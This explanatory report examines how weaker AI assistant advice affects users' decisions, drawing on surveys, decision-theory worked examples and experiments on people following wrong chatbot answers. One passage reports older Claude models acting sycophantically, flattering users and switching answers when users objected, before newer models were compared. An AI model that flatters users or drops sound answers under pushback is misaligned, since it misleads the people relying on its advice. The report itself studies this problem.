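# How weaker advice from AI assistants affects users' decisions, plans and strategies

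## What it means to rely on an AI assistant for a decision

An AI assistant is a general-purpose program that answers people in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and by August 2026 more than a billion people were using it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Many people ask assistants questions they might once have asked a doctor, an accountant or a friend, and some follow the advice. Providers, the companies that run the assistants, often change their products, and a fault, a cost-cutting measure or a deliberate restriction can make the advice worse while someone is relying on it.

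How much a worse answer matters depends largely on what the user wanted from it. Sometimes the user wants a fact or a piece of text, such as a more formal version of an email. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists of about a million messages, gives the example of a runner who wants the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Sometimes the user wants to know what to do. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports that Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for a doctor's appointment or simply monitor an ailment. Help with choosing among actions, making a plan or setting a strategy is called decision support.

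The runner can check the qualifying times on the race's website, and the person with the email can read it before sending it. Wilson has no comparable check, because she will experience only one of her two options. If she stays at work and the ailment clears up, she won't know whether a visit would have caught something. If it gets worse, she will find out too late to change that decision.

It can also take a very long time to find out whether advice was good. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, written by a finance professor, describes a woman, Suzy, who gets a retirement plan from a chatbot. The plan may have ignored her spouse's age and poor health, which can reverse the right choice about when to claim her state pension. It may also have missed that a suggested account conversion would raise her health insurance premiums two years later. Suzy may never learn whether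 the plan was right for her.

Many decisions cannot be checked against a correct answer, even in principle. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested AI advice on 30 choice problems. They could score accuracy where a problem had a correct answer, but could not directly measure decision quality where the best choice depended on the participant's own preferences.

People do check AI-generated plans, if informally. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025) studied how people use ChatGPT for long-term life plans. Participants asked themselves whether the advice seemed realistic and fitted their situation, and most treated the plan as a provisional outline. These checks are sensible, but they only catch advice that looks wrong, so they can miss an omission such as a future premium left out of a retirement plan.

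### How many people ask for advice

Estimates of how often people ask AI assistants for advice depend heavily on what counts as advice. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by intent and classed 49% as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" (requests for a piece of output) and 11% as "Expressing". They argue that much of ChatGPT's economic value lies in decision support. But "Asking" includes "Who was president after Lincoln?" as well as questions about choosing a health plan, so 49% far overstates the share of messages that seek advice. "Asking" also misses some advice, since a request for a printable injury-recovery plan counts as "Doing".

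Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applied a much stricter test to about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. It counted only those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for general information. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The definition would presumably exclude a shop owner's question about pricing, so the share of conversations involving any kind of decision support is probably higher than 6%.

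Surveys count people instead of messages, so someone who asks for advice twice a year still counts as a user. In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026); 42% of all adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Four months later, Pew gave respondents a list of eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% of adults picked at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The longer list probably accounts for much of the jump from 20%. Fifteen percent picked the item closest to a pure decision, whether to go to a doctor.

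Estimates of how many people use AI for financial decisions vary just as widely. In April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers. Its *AI Consumer Research* found that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, and 61% of those, or about one adult in ten, asked it to suggest what they should do. Lloyds Bank, by contrast, estimates that more than 28 million UK adults, roughly half of the total, used chatbots for financial guidance within a year, according to Raconteur. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. In the United States, about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, according to a Gallup poll covered by Fortune (2026).

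In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), the same 121 participants answered a questionnaire covering all three uses, so the uses can be compared, although the sample was small and not representative. Of these participants, 79% used a chatbot for information at least a few times a week, 54% for writing and editing, and 45% for advice on personal decisions.

Users also often ask for advice without following it. The FCA found that 62% to 80% of consumers who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, depending on the product, compared the advice with other sources. Only 14% to 25% said they followed the suggestion.

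### What surveys of harm can show

Two widely quoted surveys estimate the harm from wrong AI advice. The more recent is Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026). The polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults in July 2026 for Uswitch, a commercial price-comparison service. Opinium asked the 837 who had turned to a chatbot for advice whether one had "ever" given them advice that turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem, and 23% said yes. The five million in the headline is therefore an estimate for the whole adult population based on about 190 people. A quarter of them reported a financial loss, so the estimate of 1.3 million people losing money is based on fewer than 50. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset, at 30%.

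The other survey comes from Pearl.com, which sells AI answers backed by a network of human experts. It commissioned the research firm Censuswide to survey 2,000 Americans in 2025 (FA Magazine, 2025). One widely repeated result is that 19% lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, but reports differ on whether this means 19% of all respondents or 19% of those who took financial advice from AI. PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) applies the figure to all 2,000 adults. Kessel's *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI* (2025) uses the narrower group in its headline and all Americans in its text. Pew Research Center counted 33% of US adults as chatbot users in 2024 and 49% in early 2026. If 19% of all adults had lost money this way, they would make up roughly 40% to 60% of everyone who used a chatbot for anything. Either the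 figure applies to the narrower group, or the people surveyed used AI much more than Americans in general.

Pearl has an obvious interest in the finding because it sells the remedy, though that doesn't make the number false. The bigger problem is that people who answer "yes" to Uswitch's question are reporting their own belief that the advice was wrong and that it caused the problem, and they could be mistaken about either. Someone who bought shares on a chatbot's suggestion and saw them fall may have had reasonable advice and bad luck. Suzy, who hasn't yet noticed her insurance premiums, would answer "no". The surveys are decent evidence that a fair number of people blame a chatbot for a real loss, but they can't establish a rate of harm or show whether the advice was worse than the assistant's usual standard.

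It also helps to ask about benefits. In a Harris Poll survey for the personal-finance site NerdWallet, 29% of the chatbot users who answered the question said the chatbot had hurt their financial situation, and 39% said it had helped.

Gallup came closer to a useful measure in late 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that, among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. The full question, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, refers to a provider the respondent "otherwise would have seen". It therefore compares what respondents did with what they would have done without the chatbot, though they have to judge the latter for themselves. Some of the skipped visits were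 surely unnecessary, and in those cases the advice saved patients time and money.

### What stands between a question and an answer

Wilson types her question into a box labelled ChatGPT. That label covers several separate parts, and the provider can change any of them without changing the label.

The model is the trained network that produces the text. Chatterji and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models that have run as ChatGPT, and note that the provider occasionally updates a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The provider also attaches standing instructions, called the system prompt, to every query, and the user normally doesn't see them. An instruction to keep answers short could make the model leave out the one sentence telling Wilson which symptoms mean she should see a doctor today.

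Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider can set how much of it to allow. Less reasoning is faster and cheaper. It may make no difference to a question about a marathon time, but it might determine whether the answer to Wilson's question takes account of a medicine she mentioned three messages earlier. Providers may also use routing, which automatically chooses the model that answers a request. A short, casual question about a sore throat can look easy, so a router could send it to a smaller model even if the full story is complicated. Safeguards also screen requests for dangerous content. When one triggers, the assistant may refuse, or the system may hand the request to a less capable model (a fallback). A question about the dose of a strong painkiller could trigger a safeguard as easily for a patient as for someone planning harm.

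There is direct evidence that changing the model alone changes the advice. Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed to anxious thoughts the user had described elsewhere in the conversation. A person who came back to "Claude" after the update would have got different advice on the same problem. This change improved the advice, but other changes have made it worse, some by accident and some by the provider's choice.

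### Degraded advice and the baseline

Degraded advice is advice worse than the same assistant normally gives, or worse than the provider has led the user to expect. Whether it does harm depends instead on how it compares with the baseline, meaning what the user would have done or consulted without the assistant.

Weaker advice from an assistant can still help a user, depending on what they would have relied on otherwise. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of adults in households earning under $24,000 a year had used AI for health questions because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Someone in the poorer group might otherwise have only a web search or nothing at all, so a somewhat degraded answer could still leave them better off. The same answer could hurt someone who used the assistant instead of calling a good doctor. Even an assistant's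 best advice can do harm if the user gave up something better to get it.

It is hard to observe what people would have done without an AI assistant. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from its transcripts whom people would have asked instead, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind. One option is to simulate the difference. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a study in which Taha Choukhmane of MIT and his co-authors had 1,000 adults write prompts asking an AI model for financial advice, then simulated their lifetime finances with and without following it. Overall, following the advice left people with more savings. The advice differed from what human experts would suggest mostly on complicated requests, such as how to handle a job loss. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the study rightly compares following the advice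 with not following it, which Uswitch and Pearl did not do.

Bad advice can harm users through delay or distortion. Delay is harm from acting, or seeking better help, later than the user would have with good advice. If Wilson's ailment needed treatment and the assistant told her to keep an eye on it, her treatment starts weeks late, even if she ends up with the same doctor and the same prescription. Distortion is harm from advice that moves the user towards an option that serves their own aims less well. Suzy's account conversion would be an example if it costs her more in premiums than it saves, even if she acts promptly and confidently.

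The difference between accuracy and reliability also matters for any standard that a provider might have to meet. An assistant is accurate if it is right on average, and reliable if it is consistently as good as its users have reason to expect. Suppose one assistant gives sound advice in 90 cases out of 100 every week. Another gives sound advice in 95 cases out of 100 in four weeks out of five, and in 70 in the fifth, when a cheaper model is answering. Both average 90, but the second assistant's users have learned from the good weeks how much to check its answers. In the fifth week they receive six times as many bad answers as in a good week, and they check too little.

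The phrase "reason to expect" matters here because some users expect too much. Over a third of consumers believe that AI health advice is always accurate, according to the UK results of Deloitte's May 2026 survey, *Digital Consumer Trends*. No assistant could meet that expectation, and a sensible standard wouldn't require it. The assistant's past performance and what the provider has promised or charged for are better grounds for an expectation. Users can also be wrong about their protection. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong.

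## Why a small loss of quality can cost more in a plan than in a single answer

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, measures the value of advice by its effect on the decision. The usual definition, given in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), is the best average payoff a person can get with the advice minus the best average payoff they could get without it. By this measure, advice that would never change what the person does has no value, even if it is true. An error does serious harm when the stakes are high and nobody catches it in time.

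### A worked example

Suppose a baker is deciding whether to open a second shop. The shop is equally likely to gain her 100,000 or lose her 80,000. If she doesn't open it, she neither gains nor loses. Without advice, opening the shop is worth 10,000 on average (half of 100,000 minus half of 80,000), so she should open it if she cares only about the average.

Now give her an adviser who is right with probability q, whether the shop would succeed or fail. If she follows the advice, she gains 100,000 when the shop would succeed and the adviser recognises this. She loses 80,000 when the shop would fail and the adviser misses it. Otherwise she stays at zero. Her average result is:

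½ × q × 100,000 − ½ × (1 − q) × 80,000 = 90,000q − 40,000

She ends up with 41,000 on average if her adviser is right 90% of the time, and 23,000 if the adviser is right 70% of the time. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 900, because every wrong recommendation makes her either miss a gain of 100,000 or lose 80,000. By comparison, someone who is given a wrong phone number has to make a second call.

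The 70% adviser is still well worth having, since the baker would end up with 23,000 instead of the 10,000 achievable alone. But a drop of only 20 points in accuracy removes 58% of the benefit of having an adviser, because the 90% adviser adds 31,000 to what the baker could achieve alone and the 70% adviser adds 13,000.

If the adviser is right less than about 55.6% of the time, the baker does better on average by ignoring the advice. An adviser who is right 54% of the time provides some information, but too little to change the best decision. Even after hearing "don't open", the baker would do better on average by opening. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* makes the same point with an exercise in which an informative signal has no value for the decision at hand.

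The 90% adviser is also at least as good as the 70% adviser for every other decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision whenever someone could reproduce the weaker source by adding random noise to the stronger one. If the 90% adviser reversed one recommendation in four at random, the result would be right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), so anyone with access to the 90% adviser could imitate the 70% adviser if that ever helped.

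Advisers are harder to rank when they make different kinds of mistake. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that, with only two possible states of the world, the comparison depends on how often each adviser approves a bad option and how often each rejects a good one. Suppose a bold adviser approves 90% of good shops and 30% of bad ones, while a cautious adviser approves 70% of good shops and 10% of bad ones. Both are right 80% of the time. At the baker's stakes, the bold adviser is slightly better, at 33,000 against 31,000. If a failed shop would cost 200,000, the cautious adviser is better, at 25,000 against 15,000. So when a provider changes its assistant, unchanged average accuracy doesn't show that users are equally well off.

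### What it costs not to know

Suppose the baker's adviser is an AI assistant that has been right 90% of the time. The provider then changes something without telling her, and the assistant is now right 70% of the time. She keeps following its advice, and her average result falls from 41,000 to 23,000.

If she had known that the assistant had got worse, she could have switched to a human consultant. Suppose the consultant is right 90% of the time and charges 5,000. Switching would have left her with 36,000. So only 5,000 of her loss was unavoidable, and she lost the other 13,000 because she didn't know.

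This depends on the baker having a better option. If the only good consultant charged 20,000, she would do best to keep following the weakened assistant, and a warning would not change her result. Even without a consultant, a warning would help if the assistant became bad enough. At 50% accuracy, following it is worth 5,000, less than the 10,000 from ignoring it.

Whether the weakened assistant helps or harms a baker depends on what advice the baker would otherwise have had. It leaves a baker who would have had no advice 13,000 better off, and one who would have hired the 5,000 consultant 13,000 worse off.

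The baker's mistake fits a model in *Confidence and Organizations* (2026). In the model, a signal reveals the truth with some probability and is otherwise pure noise, and the person receiving it acts as if that probability were higher or lower than it is. When two outcomes are equally likely, an adviser who is right 90% of the time reveals the truth 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, while one who is right 70% of the time reveals it only 40% of the time. The baker takes a 70% assistant for a 90% one, and so treats it as twice as informative as it is, even though the two accuracy rates differ by only 20 percentage points.

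Users can also lose by following the wrong answers, even if they follow about the right number overall. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates losses caused by relying too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell good recommendations from bad. Suppose the baker follows the 70% assistant seven times in ten and does the opposite the other three times. If she picks those three at random, she will be right 58% of the time and average 12,200, far less than if she had followed every recommendation. If she could pick out exactly the wrong recommendations, she would average 50,000 with the same 70% rate of reliance. Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice won't help them much unless it also helps them work out which advice to doubt.

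Disclosure also has limits, because people are bad at judging what a source of information is worth. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models people who read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, and so will pay too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. A baker like that might hear about the drop in accuracy and still undervalue the consultant.

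Delay adds to these losses, which all come from choosing the wrong option. Suppose that each week she spends undecided costs her 2,000 in rent on the empty premises. If weak advice leads her to spend three weeks collecting figures she doesn't need, she loses 6,000. If she discovers the drop in quality after three weeks and then hires the consultant, she ends up with 30,000 on average, compared with 36,000 if the provider had told her at the start and 23,000 if she had never found out. The 30,000 figure assumes that the premises are still available. In medicine, delay can matter much more than the choice itself, because a condition can get worse during the wait.

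### How errors build up over several steps

The baker's first question had two possible answers. If she goes ahead, she will need a plan, which contains many pieces of advice that depend on one another. The lease has to allow an oven, the loan has to arrive before the deposit is due, and the permit has to cover the food she wants to sell.

*Decision Theory FAQ* explains that in a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and outcomes, the chance of a whole sequence of events is the product of the probabilities along it. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 98% chance, the plan works 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it works 60% of the time. A user would probably never notice the three-point difference on each step, but it lowers the plan's chance of success by 22 points.

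Suppose the second shop is a sound idea that will gain 100,000 if all ten steps succeed and lose 80,000 if any of them fails. At 98% per step, the plan is worth about 67,000 on average, and at 95% it is worth about 28,000. The three-point drop costs the baker an average of 39,000, more than twice what she lost when the assistant's accuracy on the single question of whether to open fell by 20 points. At 92% per step, the plan loses money on average, and she would do better not to open the shop.

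These figures assume that the chance of a step succeeding is the same whatever happened at the other steps. Real errors often come in clusters. If an assistant has misunderstood which town the shop is in, its advice on the permit, the rent and the taxes may all be wrong. If each step is still 95% likely to be right, clustering makes the whole plan more likely to be right, because the errors fall on fewer plans. The plan works 95% of the time in the extreme case where all ten steps are right or all ten are wrong, and only 50% of the time if no plan has more than one error. The 60% figure is therefore closer to the bad end of the range. However, a plan hit by clustered errors goes wrong in several places at once.

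The calculation also assumes that nobody checks for errors. The table gives the chance that the whole plan works if the user catches and fixes a share of the errors before they do damage.

| Success per step before checking | No errors caught | Half caught | Four in five caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 92% | 43% | 66% | 85% |

A careful user with a 95% assistant does better than a careless user with a 98% one. People can therefore make up for a lot of mediocre advice by checking it, but a hidden drop in quality gives them no reason to check more. Someone who has found that a 98% assistant rarely needs checking is in the first column, and if quality falls to 95% without their knowledge, their figure drops from 82% to 60%. A warning that led them to catch half the errors would raise it to 78%.

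Many plans also have more room for error than this one. A shop can open two weeks late or sell fewer kinds of bread, and a good planner leaves spare time and money for the steps that go wrong. An assistant's advice about how much to leave may therefore matter more than its advice on any particular step.

### When it is too late to correct a mistake

Checking only helps while there is still time to change course. If the baker in the original example rents a market stall first, she can abandon a failing shop after losing 20,000 instead of 80,000. Opening without any advice is then worth 40,000 on average. The 90% adviser raises this to 44,000, so its advice is worth 4,000, compared with 31,000 when she stood to lose 80,000. The 70% adviser is worth nothing, because following it would leave her with 32,000 on average, less than she would make by opening without advice. People who can test an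 idea cheaply don't need very good advice, so a drop in its quality most hurts those who can't.

It is hard to back out of a mountain climb once it is under way. In August 2026, three novice climbers used AI, YouTube and a smartphone app to plan an ascent of Mount Shasta, a volcano of about 14,000 feet in northern California, according to FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*. Their route, Clear Creek, is the easiest way up according to the U.S. Forest Service, but no established trail leads to the summit and people have died there. The men left camp at about 3 a.m. with food and water for an eight-hour climb, but took 16 hours to reach the top. On the way down, the phone they were using to navigate died, they strayed off the route in the dark, and one of them injured a knee. They spent the night at about 11,000 feet without enough food,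 water or warm clothing. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning.

It is unclear how much of this was the assistant's fault. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) reports that the climbers had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for their route and packing, and that, according to the sheriff's office, Gemini had told them to bring far too little food and water. Engadget's *PSA* attributes the eight-hour estimate to Gemini too, but the sheriff's statement describes it only as the climbers' plan. If they told Gemini that they expected to be out for eight hours, its packing advice may have been reasonable given that mistaken estimate. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, thought that the men had also made bad decisions. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026).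 There is also no sign that Gemini was performing below its usual standard that week, so the case is not evidence about the effects of degraded advice.

It does show how a moderate error can grow. Whoever came up with the eight-hour figure, it determined how much food and water the men carried, so they were wrong about those too. They could have fixed all this before leaving home by calling the ranger station, as the sheriff's office advises, but once they were high on the mountain they could only fix it by turning back.

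They had several chances to turn around. The local rule is to turn around at noon if you haven't reached the summit. At 1 p.m. they were at 11,000 feet and discussed going down. At 3 p.m. one group of climbers advised them to turn around and another encouraged them to continue. They went on, although they weren't feeling well. A plan with a firm turnaround time would probably have saved them even with the wrong amount of food.

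Meyers had seen two other incidents involving AI that year, and none in earlier years. One visitor carried an AI-generated map that he called "terrible, like really bad", and a woman had camped in a prohibited area on ChatGPT's suggestion. Neither needed a rescue. Three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the worst advice doesn't always do the most damage.

A voter registration deadline is a single fact that someone asking a chatbot could check on an official website in a minute. But their plan to vote depends on it. If the chatbot gives a date that is too late, they may miss the deadline, and the correct date will then be no use to them.

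NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three answers from Claude were wrong or outdated, as were about one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results.

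The gap between 13.9% and 5.9% matters because some errors are much worse than others. If a chatbot gives a registration deadline that is a week too early, the voter registers early and loses nothing, but if the date is a week too late, the voter may lose the chance to register. In one case NPR saw, Claude gave a Michigan voter online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. The same asymmetry applies to the bold and cautious advisers. An assistant that is unsure of a deadline should give the earlier date and tell the user to confirm it.

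Leaving out information can do as much damage as getting a date wrong. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the answers in English, 12% were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% had the main point right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. Someone who followed one of these incomplete answers could have had their ballot rejected even though nothing in the answer was false. Voting is a short plan in which every step has to succeed, so an answer that gets four steps right and leaves out the fifth can make the whole plan fail.

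The models gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time in English but 55% in Spanish. A voter who asks only in Spanish has no way to see that gap. The study probably overstates the national error rate, since the researchers chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces.

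None of this shows how many people missed a deadline because of a chatbot, or whether they would have done better without one. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a research summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that people in Britain who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. Chatbots may compare less well on voter registration deadlines. These differ between US states and change with each election cycle, as States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out, and a voter who searches for one has a good chance of finding the state's own page.

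A voter whom officials turn away at the polls learns that something went wrong, but a user making a financial decision like Suzy's retirement plan may never find out. The finance professor writing in Live Science calls financial advice a "credence good", the economists' term for a service whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after paying for it. He argues that obvious failures are relatively safe because they send people to a professional sooner, while a fluent wrong answer is more dangerous because it leaves the user feeling no need to call anyone. He doesn't measure this, but it fits the baker's case, where most of the loss came from her never thinking to hire a consultant.

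Slow feedback also makes it hard for one person to notice that an assistant has got worse. Suppose the baker thinks there is a 10% chance that a recent update has cut her assistant's accuracy from 90% to 70%. The assistant recommends opening the shop, and the shop fails. Shops fail after 10% of such recommendations from the good version and 30% from the bad one, so this failure should raise her estimate of that chance only to 25%. She has lost 80,000, and should still conclude that the assistant is probably fine and she was unlucky. If it had wrongly told her not to open, she would have had no result to show her that the advice was wrong.

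## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice, including wrong advice

The baker in the worked example follows every recommendation, so any drop in her assistant's accuracy fully affects her results. Real users ignore some advice and follow some only partly, so how much a weaker assistant hurts them depends on how much they rely on it. Researchers can measure this reliance by controlling which answers an assistant gives and watching what people do.

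### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. It is five cents, but ten comes to mind at once. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random, always with a short, confident explanation.

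People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got only 45.8% of the problems right, and many of their errors were presumably the same tempting answers that the chatbot gave. Accuracy across all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chatbot, is a better measure. With a chatbot available, people got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% right when it had the wrong one. Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, the drop was about 27 points on the problems where people opened it. That assumption looks reasonable, because in the second experiment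 people who opened the chatbot at most once scored about the same as people did on a problem without one.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. It isn't always a mistake, since people using a chatbot that was wrong about half the time got about 51% of the problems right, more than they did alone. Their results imply that users would get about 31.5 + 39.5p percent of problems right, where p is the fraction the chatbot gets right. By that formula, access to the chatbot helps whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time.

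Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. This time pressure lowered accuracy but had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% of the time under pressure and 74.6% without it).

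Combining payment with feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, they were right only 45.5% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which matters because most real decisions, such as choosing a retirement plan, don't come with immediate feedback.

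### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a hard question is to admit that you don't know and find someone who does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Everyone saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and used a model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment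 with new participants, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Participants with AI attempted more questions than those without it, but the extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the three later experiments, unpaid participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2%, so the AI must also have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

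In those three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left the total unchanged if they declined. Payment had three effects on people with access to AI:

- They asked for less advice where asking was optional. In one experiment, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of a possible six.
- They got more answers right. Accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the three experiments.
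- They declined slightly more often, but never more than 8% of the time. Paid participants without AI declined between 21% and 41% of the time.

In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, paid participants without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, so by the scoring rule they lost about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and lost about 36 cents, whereas anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

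Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results, and unpaid participants declined only 1% of the time.

These participants' trust in the AI may have been reasonable. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got all but the hardest question right when the researchers tried them. Answering more questions is usually sensible with a good assistant, but it becomes a problem if people keep doing so when the assistant gets worse. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect to appear wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only questions about film details, and they acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

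### Decisions with no single right answer

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a choice much closer to ordinary decision support. They recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise the choice. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly 20 US dollars), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

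The participants saw one of two recommendations. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put 60% of the pension into high-risk products. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 20% there. To measure how much of this difference reached people's decisions, the researchers drew a line between the two recommended portfolios and found each participant's position on it:

a(p) = (A − C)·(p − C) / |A − C|²

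Here p is the participant's portfolio, A the aggressive recommendation and C the conservative one, each written as a list of the shares held in each product. The formula gives 0 for someone who copies the conservative portfolio and 1 for someone who copies the aggressive one. After adjustment for their original portfolios, people who saw the aggressive advice scored 0.37 higher on average than those who saw the conservative advice, meaning that about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.

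Of the 400 people, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

The aggressive advice raised the expected annual return of people's final portfolios by 1.2 percentage points and their volatility, the standard deviation of returns, by 2.1 points. It made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of how much return an investor gets for the risk taken:

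Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe product) / standard deviation

The ratio is (5.98 − 0.83) / 9.58, or about 0.54, for the aggressive recommendation and (2.85 − 0.83) / 3.32, or about 0.61, for the conservative one. The two are close, and the calculation assumes that the products' returns are uncorrelated. If the returns are even modestly correlated, the aggressive portfolio has the higher ratio.

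The advice may have done harm even though the Sharpe ratio didn't change. The ratio measures return relative to risk, not whether investors can afford the possible losses. People who saw the aggressive advice ended up with about 14 percentage points more of their pension in high-risk products than those who saw the conservative advice. For a saver who can't afford a large loss, that extra risk could be distortion, even if the portfolio is efficient by this measure.

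Partial reliance doesn't show that people were picking out the good parts of the advice either. After the task, 27% said their original portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Participants were asked about this belief only after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

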